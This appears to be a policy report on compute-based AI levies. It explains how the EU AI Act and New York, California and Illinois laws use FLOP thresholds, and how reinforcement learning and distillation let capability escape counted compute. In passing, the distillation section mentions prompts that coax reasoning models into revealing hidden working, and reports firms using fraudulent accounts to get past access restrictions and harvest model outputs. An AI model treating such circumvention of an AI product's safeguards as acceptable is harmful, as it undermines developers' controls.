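# Compute-based AI levies and the shift to reinforcement learning, distillation and inference compute

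## How a compute-based levy works and what it counts

A compute-based levy charges companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) based on how much computation they use to train their models. Proponents usually want the levy to fund independent evaluation. In these evaluations, outside specialists test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and check the developer's safety claims.

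No government appears to collect a full compute-based levy, but parts of one exist separately. The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which models or developers their AI safety laws cover, and from January 2027 New York will bill large developers for the cost of supervising them. Compute was a good proxy for a model's ability when nearly all of that ability came from one very large training run. Developers now get much of it from later rounds of training, from training on the outputs of a stronger model, and from letting a model work longer on each answer. A levy on the first run can miss all three sources.

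### What the money is for

Evaluators often depend on the companies they evaluate. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that many assessor organisations are small enough for a contract with a developer to compromise them, and that philanthropic funding is unreliable. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. They propose a common fund that developers would pay into and an independent non-profit would run. The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the assessor.

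Illinois instead requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). As with financial audits, the client still chooses and pays the independent auditor. The audit assesses compliance with the act rather than what a model can do.

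The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill now before New York's legislature, comes closer to the idea of an outside examiner. Introduced by two state lawmakers in late October 2026, it would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that advocates AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated one serious incident in July had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Funding does not guarantee access, but an evaluator with an assured income can more easily refuse such terms.

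Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what an S&P 500 company pays its financial auditor.

Capital spending is an awkward measure, however. Somebody has to decide which data centres count as model development and which serve customers, and a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may have very little capital spending. Training compute looked like a simpler measure. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, so a rule can apply before anyone has tested or released the model. New York's lawmakers relied on this. In the amended text that the New York State Senate published, a "frontier developer" includes a person who has only started training a model and intends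 to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A model's ability can be measured only through tests, which the levy is supposed to fund.

Compute can also be measured as a single number, which an inspector can compare with chip records and electricity bills. Very few firms can afford large amounts of compute, so a levy with a high threshold excludes universities and small companies without a list of exemptions.

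### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOPS, by contrast, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Totals for large training runs are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from very large datasets. Its compute has a simple estimate:

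pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation should count only the parameters used.

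Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the threshold set by the American states. Training it on 33.4 trillion tokens would put it just over.

Few firms reach that threshold because such large training runs are expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in real training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Newer chips lower the cost, but not enough for a university department to afford it.

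The estimate covers only pretraining, but a model continues to use compute afterwards. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, and it continues for as long as the model has users. Whoever drafts a levy has to choose which of these stages to include, and the total compute used in them is the model's counted compute. New York's lawmakers, for example, included pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

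### Who pays, and how much

Compute can serve two purposes in a levy, and people often confuse them. It can be a threshold, the amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has to pay. It can also be the levy base, the quantity that determines the size of the bill. A lawmaker need not use it for both. Koivula and Tlaie's fund uses capital spending as its base and does not use compute at all. The RAISE Act 2.0 would use a dollar threshold. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, partly to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

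Undercounting compute has different effects in the levy's base and in its threshold. If the base leaves out a fifth of the compute that went into a model, the levy raises a fifth less from that model. If the threshold test leaves out the same fifth, the levy loses the whole payment if the model was close enough to the threshold to drop below it, and otherwise loses nothing.

Existing laws use compute as a threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws. All three set the same compute threshold. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, and people still disagree about where it should be set.

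| Jurisdiction | Law | Compute threshold | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations | January 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

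The Illinois dates come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The state laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid coverage by doing its arithmetic in whole numbers.

The laws differ in what their thresholds apply to. In Europe, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", and extra duties attach to that model. The American laws use a model's compute to classify the firm that trained it. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer, and a frontier developer whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year becomes a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. California and New York share both tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York added the revenue test by amendment. Its earlier definition of a large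 developer was based on compute, and the same amendments removed a clause about models distilled from larger ones.

Who pays a levy depends heavily on whether it applies by model or by developer. Consider a company with one model that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and six that used 9 × 10^25 each. If the levy applies by model, only the largest is covered. If it applies by developer, that model makes the whole company liable, regardless of how much compute the other six used. If the company instead had seven models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, it would have used 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, possibly far more than many covered firms, but neither approach would cover it because no single model exceeded the threshold.

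### New York's assessment

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a real charge that applies only above a compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". Registration opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

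Under Section 1428 of the act, New York's Department of Financial Services is to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect operating expenses of administering the act. The section sets no basis for calculating the shares. They could depend on revenue, the number of frontier models or training compute, or they could be equal. The new office within the department that will run the scheme could settle this under its general power to make rules. The department already has experience with such charges. It has told the state legislature that assessments on the firms it regulates, mostly banks and insurers, fund all its work.

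If the office wanted to use compute as the base, it would have to ask for the figures, because the act does not list training compute among the items for the disclosure statement. The listed items are names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but the office may require further information.

Compute helps decide who pays in New York, but the statute alone doesn't show how much they pay. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers developers, receives safety incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk assessments, publishes an annual report and recommends changes to the law. It got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Its duties don't include testing models or paying others to test them. Large developers must publish a description of how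 they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the act sets aside no money for those assessments. Illinois lawmakers added a similar provision to their own bill, under which large developers would file disclosure statements and pay "proportional fees" for the cost of administering the act, according to the Daily Herald.

### An example levy in dollars

None of these charges has a published price per unit of compute, so this report uses an invented price to compare the effects of different training methods in dollars. The example levy, which no legislature has proposed, charges $100,000 for every 10^24 FLOP of counted compute, on every model at or above 10^26 FLOP. Compute determines both which models are covered and how much is charged for each.

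A model at exactly 10^26 FLOP counts as 100 units of 10^24 FLOP, so its developer pays $10 million. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer pays $50 million. This range happens to match the contribution Koivula and Tlaie wanted from each company, although this levy is charged per model. The levy adds about 7% to the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is about $140 million as calculated above.

The 500-billion-parameter model from earlier, trained on 30 trillion tokens, used 9 × 10^25 operations, so its developer owes no levy. Training it on another 3.4 trillion tokens would cost the developer about $14 million in chip time and trigger a $10 million levy, a surcharge of about 70% on the last tenth of the run. Most developers in that position would at least consider stopping early or spending the $14 million on an improvement that the levy does not count. The levy's designer could reduce this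 jump by charging only for compute above the threshold, in which case the developer of the 5 × 10^26 model would owe $40 million.

A levy of this kind can fail in two ways. It can miss a model that has the abilities that made people want evaluations but whose counted compute is below the threshold. It can also raise less revenue than it would if it counted all the compute that produced the model.

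Lost revenue and lost coverage often occur together. Suppose a developer that would have pretrained at 10^26 FLOP stops at 9 × 10^25 and makes up the difference by a method the rule does not count. The fund loses $10 million and the model is no longer covered. The fund can also lose revenue while the model stays covered. If a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, a rule that counts only pretraining would charge $20 million, while a rule that counts both would charge $40 million. Conversely, a small, cheap and very capable model at 10^25 FLOP can fall outside coverage with little loss of revenue. At the example rate, it would have owed only $1 million had there been no threshold, but its exclusion matters to anyone worried about what the model can do.

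A fund can also evaluate models that are exempt from the levy, provided that the law gives evaluators access to them. For example, its managers could spend the money collected on a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model on testing a dozen smaller models below the threshold. Without that access, exempt models could easily escape scrutiny.

The second failure takes a different form under New York's charge, which recovers a total cost by dividing it among developers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office costs $12 million a year and six developers pay $2 million each. If one falls below the compute threshold, the office still receives its $12 million, but the other five developers now pay $2.4 million each to cover the missing share.

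## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Until late 2024, post-training used so little compute that a rule could safely ignore it. Then OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning (RL), and other developers soon did the same. Within months, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would become less effective if developers kept finding their gains elsewhere. How much this matters for a levy depends on how much RL developers do and how much capability they gain from it.

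### One step of training

An RL step starts with a batch of tasks, such as maths problems with known answers. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and a checker scores every rollout. The checker can be a short program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or a set of tests that code has to pass. The training process then adjusts the model's parameters to make better rollouts more likely and worse ones less likely, and the next step begins with the slightly altered model.

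Better and worse are relative to the other attempts at the same task. In GRPO, a common method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on a rollout's advantage:

advantage = score − average score of all rollouts for that task

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though the developer has paid for 16 attempts.

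The compute goes into two operations. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. Training on that token takes about 6N, as in pretraining. So:

RL compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If the developer trains on every token the model generates, each token takes 8N operations, and generation accounts for a quarter of them. Generation usually takes up a larger share of the chips' time, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates tokens one at a time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which separate chips handle generating rollouts and training, and the training chips keep sending updated parameters to the generating ones.

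Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining. During RL it generates 2.5 × 10^13 tokens, and the developer trains on all of them. Generation takes 10^25 FLOP and training takes 3 × 10^25, for a total of 4 × 10^25. If the example levy counts only pretraining, the model is below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and its developer pays nothing. If the levy also counts RL, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer pays $12 million.

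### What belongs in the total

The formula needs two token counts because developers rarely train on everything the model generates. Khatri and colleagues drop any problem on which all attempts got the same score, and they permanently remove a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Some other recipes replace the dropped problems by generating more rollouts until the batch is full. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes another filter, which ignores low-scoring rollouts if the model has changed too much since it generated them.

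Suppose the developer in the example discards half of its rollout tokens. Generation still takes 10^25 FLOP, but updating the parameters now takes only 1.5 × 10^25. If both count, the model's total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and the levy is $10.5 million. The developer could argue, however, that only the parameter updates are training, which would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the levy to zero. A law that uses the term "reinforcement learning" without further detail doesn't settle whether generation counts.

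Checkers can also use a lot of compute. Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single right answer, so developers often have another language model score the output. DeepSeek used such a model for general tasks, with a separate marking scheme for each prompt. A judge as large as the model in the example would use about 2N FLOP per token, or another 10^25 FLOP to read every rollout once. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the original model over each rollout, to stop the new version drifting too far from it, which uses about the same amount of compute again. Each of these would add $1 million to the levy if the rule included it.

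For agent tasks, in which a model acts through software tools over many steps, the rollouts take place in test environments. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 such environments. An environment might be a software project in which the model has to restore a missing feature, and the project's own tests check the result. Running those tests takes very few floating-point operations, since ordinary software mostly uses whole numbers. But the American state laws also count integer operations, and it isn't clear whether a test suite's operations are part of the computing power used to train a model.

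Developers also use compute on runs that never become part of the released model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that its developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because RL theory is not yet developed enough to predict them. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of compute than it had in pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it could examine, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Counting compute per model would normally leave out the rest of that research and development compute.

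Training is also becoming harder to separate from ordinary use. The coding company Cursor builds its Composer models by further training an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company also serves versions of Composer to customers, uses their reactions as reward signals and releases an improved version several times a day. The tokens in those sessions are both a service to customers and RL rollouts. A levy that covers training but exempts inference would have to classify them as one or the other.

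### How large RL has become

Published figures for training after pretraining range from almost nothing to several times the compute of pretraining. The table's estimates for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra come from Epoch AI. DeepSeek and Cursor reported their own figures for V3.2 and Composer 2.5, and the Grok 4 figure comes from a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch.

| Model | Developer and date | Later training as a share of pretraining compute |
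|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft, 2025 | under 0.01% (RL only) |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia, 2025 | under 1% (RL only) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | about 5% |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 100% (RL only) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | over 10% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor, May 2026 | about 570% |

The smallest figures come from Microsoft and Nvidia, which had already fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' reasoning models, so the models had less left to learn from RL. Cursor's figure for Composer, 85% of total compute, covers "additional training and RL". This includes further pretraining on code, and Cursor doesn't report RL's share separately.

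Outside estimates of RL compute can be far off, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Epoch AI originally estimated that its RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later reported that 512 Nvidia H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner, and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours, for a total of about 147,000. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares this total with 2.8 million chip-hours for pretraining, which makes it about 5%. The H800 does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100, so at the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 147,000 chip-hours is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of Epoch's original estimate. The 5% includes R1-Zero. The run that produced R1 itself took only about 41,000 chip-hours, or 1.5%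 of pretraining.

Estimates for OpenAI are rougher. The company said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI takes this to mean RL compute alone, because OpenAI's chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on a hard maths competition with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that had been its entire training. Epoch AI could not put a FLOP figure on either model but thought both had probably used less RL compute than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It expected RL compute to catch up within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, and then to slow to the growth rate of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

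Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the same trend in dollar terms in January 2025. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was then enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions. At the rental prices used earlier, an RL stage that cost somewhat more than $140 million would pass the American threshold without any pretraining.

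Early in 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and its GPT-5 series all shared one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training had driven 18 months of gains. If so, a levy on pretraining would have charged the same amount for each, and a measure of effective compute based on pretraining loss would not have reflected those gains either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish how they split compute between pretraining and RL for their current models, so Composer 2.5 is probably the best recent evidence of how far the balance can shift.

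### What the compute buys

If RL were a poor use of compute, developers would have little reason to move training into it, and a levy that ignored it would lose less. The best-known case that RL is inefficient comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, the model predicts every token and then sees the correct one, which gives it at most about 16 bits of information per token, and about 3 bits once it predicts well. In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model receives at most one bit for a whole rollout. Rollouts ran to more than 10,000 tokens in o1's generation and could exceed a million on long agent tasks. Ord concludes that the move to RL cuts the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

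Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on learning, and that a checker that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. A bit about whether the model solved the problem may also be far more valuable than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. He guesses that the inefficiency will make RL's gains narrow, with great skill at the tasks developers choose and less improvement elsewhere. That wouldn't reassure an evaluator much, because the levy's fund exists to test models that excel at breaking into computer systems, even if they excel at nothing else.

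Ord's other argument, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes and disputes, is based on two charts OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots accuracy against RL compute, and the other plots it against the compute used while answering. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord adds that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which require the extra compute again at every use.

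Epoch AI largely accepts the point about longer answers but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the charts had few points for estimating a slope. RL was also a small part of OpenAI's costs at the time, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. The information argument also can't explain the shallow slope by itself. Wasting a constant share of compute shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope gets shallower only if the wasted share grows during training, which may happen as rollouts get longer.

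Khatri and colleagues provide better measurements, although on much smaller models than o1 or o3. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours training mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and tested it regularly on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the paper's largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results at 100,000.

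For the paper's own recipe, B was about 2, so the model makes 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. A developer that stops at three times C_mid instead of ten uses 70% less RL compute and gives up about a tenth of the improvement. The levy charges every operation at the same rate, so it slightly increases the incentive to stop early. It increases that incentive much more if stopping early would keep the model below the threshold.

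The training method mattered as much as the amount of compute. Some methods levelled off at much lower scores than others, however long they ran. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61% of the problems, but would barely change a count of operations. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much RL compute. Epoch AI cites the same study against Ord, because the best method's slope was more than twice that of GRPO.

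A model can also keep improving after it plateaus on one set of problems. Cursor says that when Composer began to solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

A more recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason why a small amount of RL can improve a model substantially. The study used RL to train two open models on 48,000 maths problems, then compared the strategies that one of them, Qwen3-14B, used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, and some of those strategies might have appeared in a larger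 sample. RL seems mostly to have made the model more reliable by changing how often it chose strategies it had already learned in pretraining.

That run had 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 rollouts per problem of up to 16,384 tokens, for a total of at most 2.7 × 10^10 tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the compute needed to pretrain such a model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. Yet the model's first-attempt success rate on BoxNet, a planning task not included in the training, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Other results were mixed, and the other model, Google's Gemma 3, got worse at first attempts on BoxNet after training on the same problems.

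Cheng and colleagues also tested whether RL compute predicts performance. They fitted two kinds of curve and checked how well each forecast performance later in training. The forecasts' reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested. A regulator who knew exactly how much RL a model had received would still know fairly little about what it could do.

Evidence from leading models is less controlled but points to large gains. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though other things changed in the same period. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the new training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration,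 pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million.

### Large RL and small RL under the levy

When RL makes up a large share of training, counting all training compute solves most of the problem. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and divides it as Cursor did, with 15% in the base model and 85% in later training. The base model accounts for only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so a levy on that alone collects nothing. A levy on all the training collects $20 million. The drafter still has to decide how to treat discarded rollouts and judge models, but in this case those decisions would change the amount owed by a few million dollars at most. They determine whether the developer owes anything only when a model is near the threshold, like the one with 200 billion parameters.

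Counting post-training compute as well as pretraining hardly helps when a small amount of RL greatly improves a model. Suppose, converting an illustration from Epoch AI into FLOP, that a model needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^24 of conventional post-training, so its developer owes $20.2 million. With newer post-training methods, the developer gets the same performance from 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the same 2 × 10^24 of post-training. It reports all 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is well below the threshold, so it owes nothing. Even without a threshold, it would owe only $2.2 million.

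The levy on DeepSeek-R1's entire post-training would be about $20,000. Better ways of grading a model's output can reduce the levy further. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a new way to write the marking schemes used to train research agents, which search for sources and write reports from them. After 140 RL steps, its agent matched the average score that an earlier system, DR Tulu, had reached after 1,900. Training cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu. The RL took 750 chip-hours, or about four days on eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Even if the chips had run at full speed, the RL would have added less than $100 to the levy.

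## Distillation from larger models

Microsoft and Nvidia kept their RL small through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student can gain abilities that cost the teacher's developer hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, sometimes for a few hundred dollars of extra training. A levy that counts only the student's own training charges almost nothing for those abilities.

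### How a student learns from a teacher

A student gets the most information from each token by matching the teacher's probabilities. At every point in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pretraining, the target is whichever token actually came next, with 100% for that token and 0% for all the others. In this kind of distillation, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 1%. The student learns the answer, and also that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Tuesday. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over the text:

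loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the two models' probabilities are equal. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) notes that distillation has produced better models than ordinary pretraining in Google's Gemma and Gemini families, though researchers still disagree about why it works.

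The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. In practice, the developer has to run the teacher on its own chips, because companies that sell access to a model return the text and at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. This method therefore suits a firm distilling its own model, or anyone distilling a model whose parameters are free to download.

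Training on the teacher's written answers needs much less access, and anyone with an account can do it. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts and saves the replies, including the teacher's working if it is visible. It throws out wrong answers where it can check them, then fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining replies token by token. Companies often show customers only a summary of a reasoning model's working, so outsiders look for prompts that make the model reveal the full version.

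The weakness of this method is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. A developer can deal with this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them. With access to the teacher's probabilities, the developer can score each token of an attempt by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student then gets a signal for every token, while pass-or-fail RL gives it one for the whole attempt. With access only to the teacher's answers, the developer can have the teacher rate an attempt out of ten or pick the better of two, and use the result as the reward in RL.

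Token-by-token grading by a teacher can take far less compute than RL. For its 2025 report on the Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team tried both methods on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teachers' written answers. The student initially solved 55% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition. RL raised its score to 68% in 17,920 chip-hours, while grading by a teacher raised it to 74% in 1,800.

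### What students achieve, and at what cost

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples. Three-quarters of the examples were reasoning from R1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 73% on AIME 2024, compared with 80% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no teacher, and it scored only 47%.

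If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At the example levy's rate, that is $150. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain the base model, which would add $350,000 if the levy had no threshold.

The s1 experiment, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published a few weeks later, used far less data. The researchers collected 59,000 questions, picked 1,000 that were hard and varied, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write out its working for each. Fine-tuning another 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That would cost about $14 at the rental price used earlier, and the levy would be about one dollar. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 questions took more than 50 times as long and added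 only three points.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. The student model probably already had the knowledge it needed, and the examples trained it to work at length and check its answers. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with RL, which mostly changed how often a model used strategies it already had. So s1 is weak evidence that spending $14 can transfer a new ability from one model to another.

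By 2026, distillation had reached an industrial scale. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, as Just Security reported. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. One campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted the reasoning of two recent Claude models, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some operators secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and others bought transcripts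 from resellers.

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six firms that they say extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They describe distillation as the core of these firms' strategy and say it has shortened development times and cut training costs.

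DeepSeek said in its report on R1 that it had not deliberately added synthetic data in the last phase of pretraining the base model, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any company that trains on recent web pages will distil other companies' models to some extent in this way.

The accused firms make strong models. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that the three laboratories named in February all ranked in the top 15 on Artificial Analysis, a performance leaderboard. Their rankings don't show how much Claude contributed to their performance, since they also do large amounts of pretraining and RL. Training on the harvested text takes little compute. If each reply in the 151-million-exchange campaign ran to 2,000 tokens and the student had 32 billion active parameters, training once on all the replies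 would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and add about $6,000 to the levy.

### When distillation saves compute

These students looked cheap partly because somebody else had already trained the teacher. A full count of the compute for matching a teacher's probabilities has three parts:

total compute ≈ student's training + running the teacher on the student's data + teacher's training

The first part is about 6 × student parameters × student tokens, as in pretraining. The second is about 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens, because the teacher processes the text but is not trained on it. For example, a student with 20 billion parameters that trains on 8.3 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with a trillion active parameters uses about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to process the same tokens, or 17 times as much. A developer can reduce the teacher's compute by using a smaller teacher, or by saving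 its output probabilities and reusing them for several students.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and tested how well each student predicted ordinary text. Distillation was more efficient only under two conditions. The student's training had to be fairly short for its size, because with enough data ordinary training caught up. The teacher also had to exist already or have some use beyond a single student. When they included the compute used to train the teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gave a better model for the same total compute.

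Distillation saves compute when it reuses a teacher model that someone would have trained anyway, so a company without a teacher can't save compute by training one just to distil it once.

Busbridge and colleagues found that, past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. They call this the capacity gap. In some other runs, the student outperformed its teacher. These experiments used models that were small by current standards and tested text prediction rather than reasoning, but the performance of R1's students also varied with their size. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 29% of AIME 2024. A student the same size as its teacher can nearly match it. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each of several fields, such as maths and coding, and distilled them all into V3.2, which scored only slightly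 below the specialists before further RL closed the gap.

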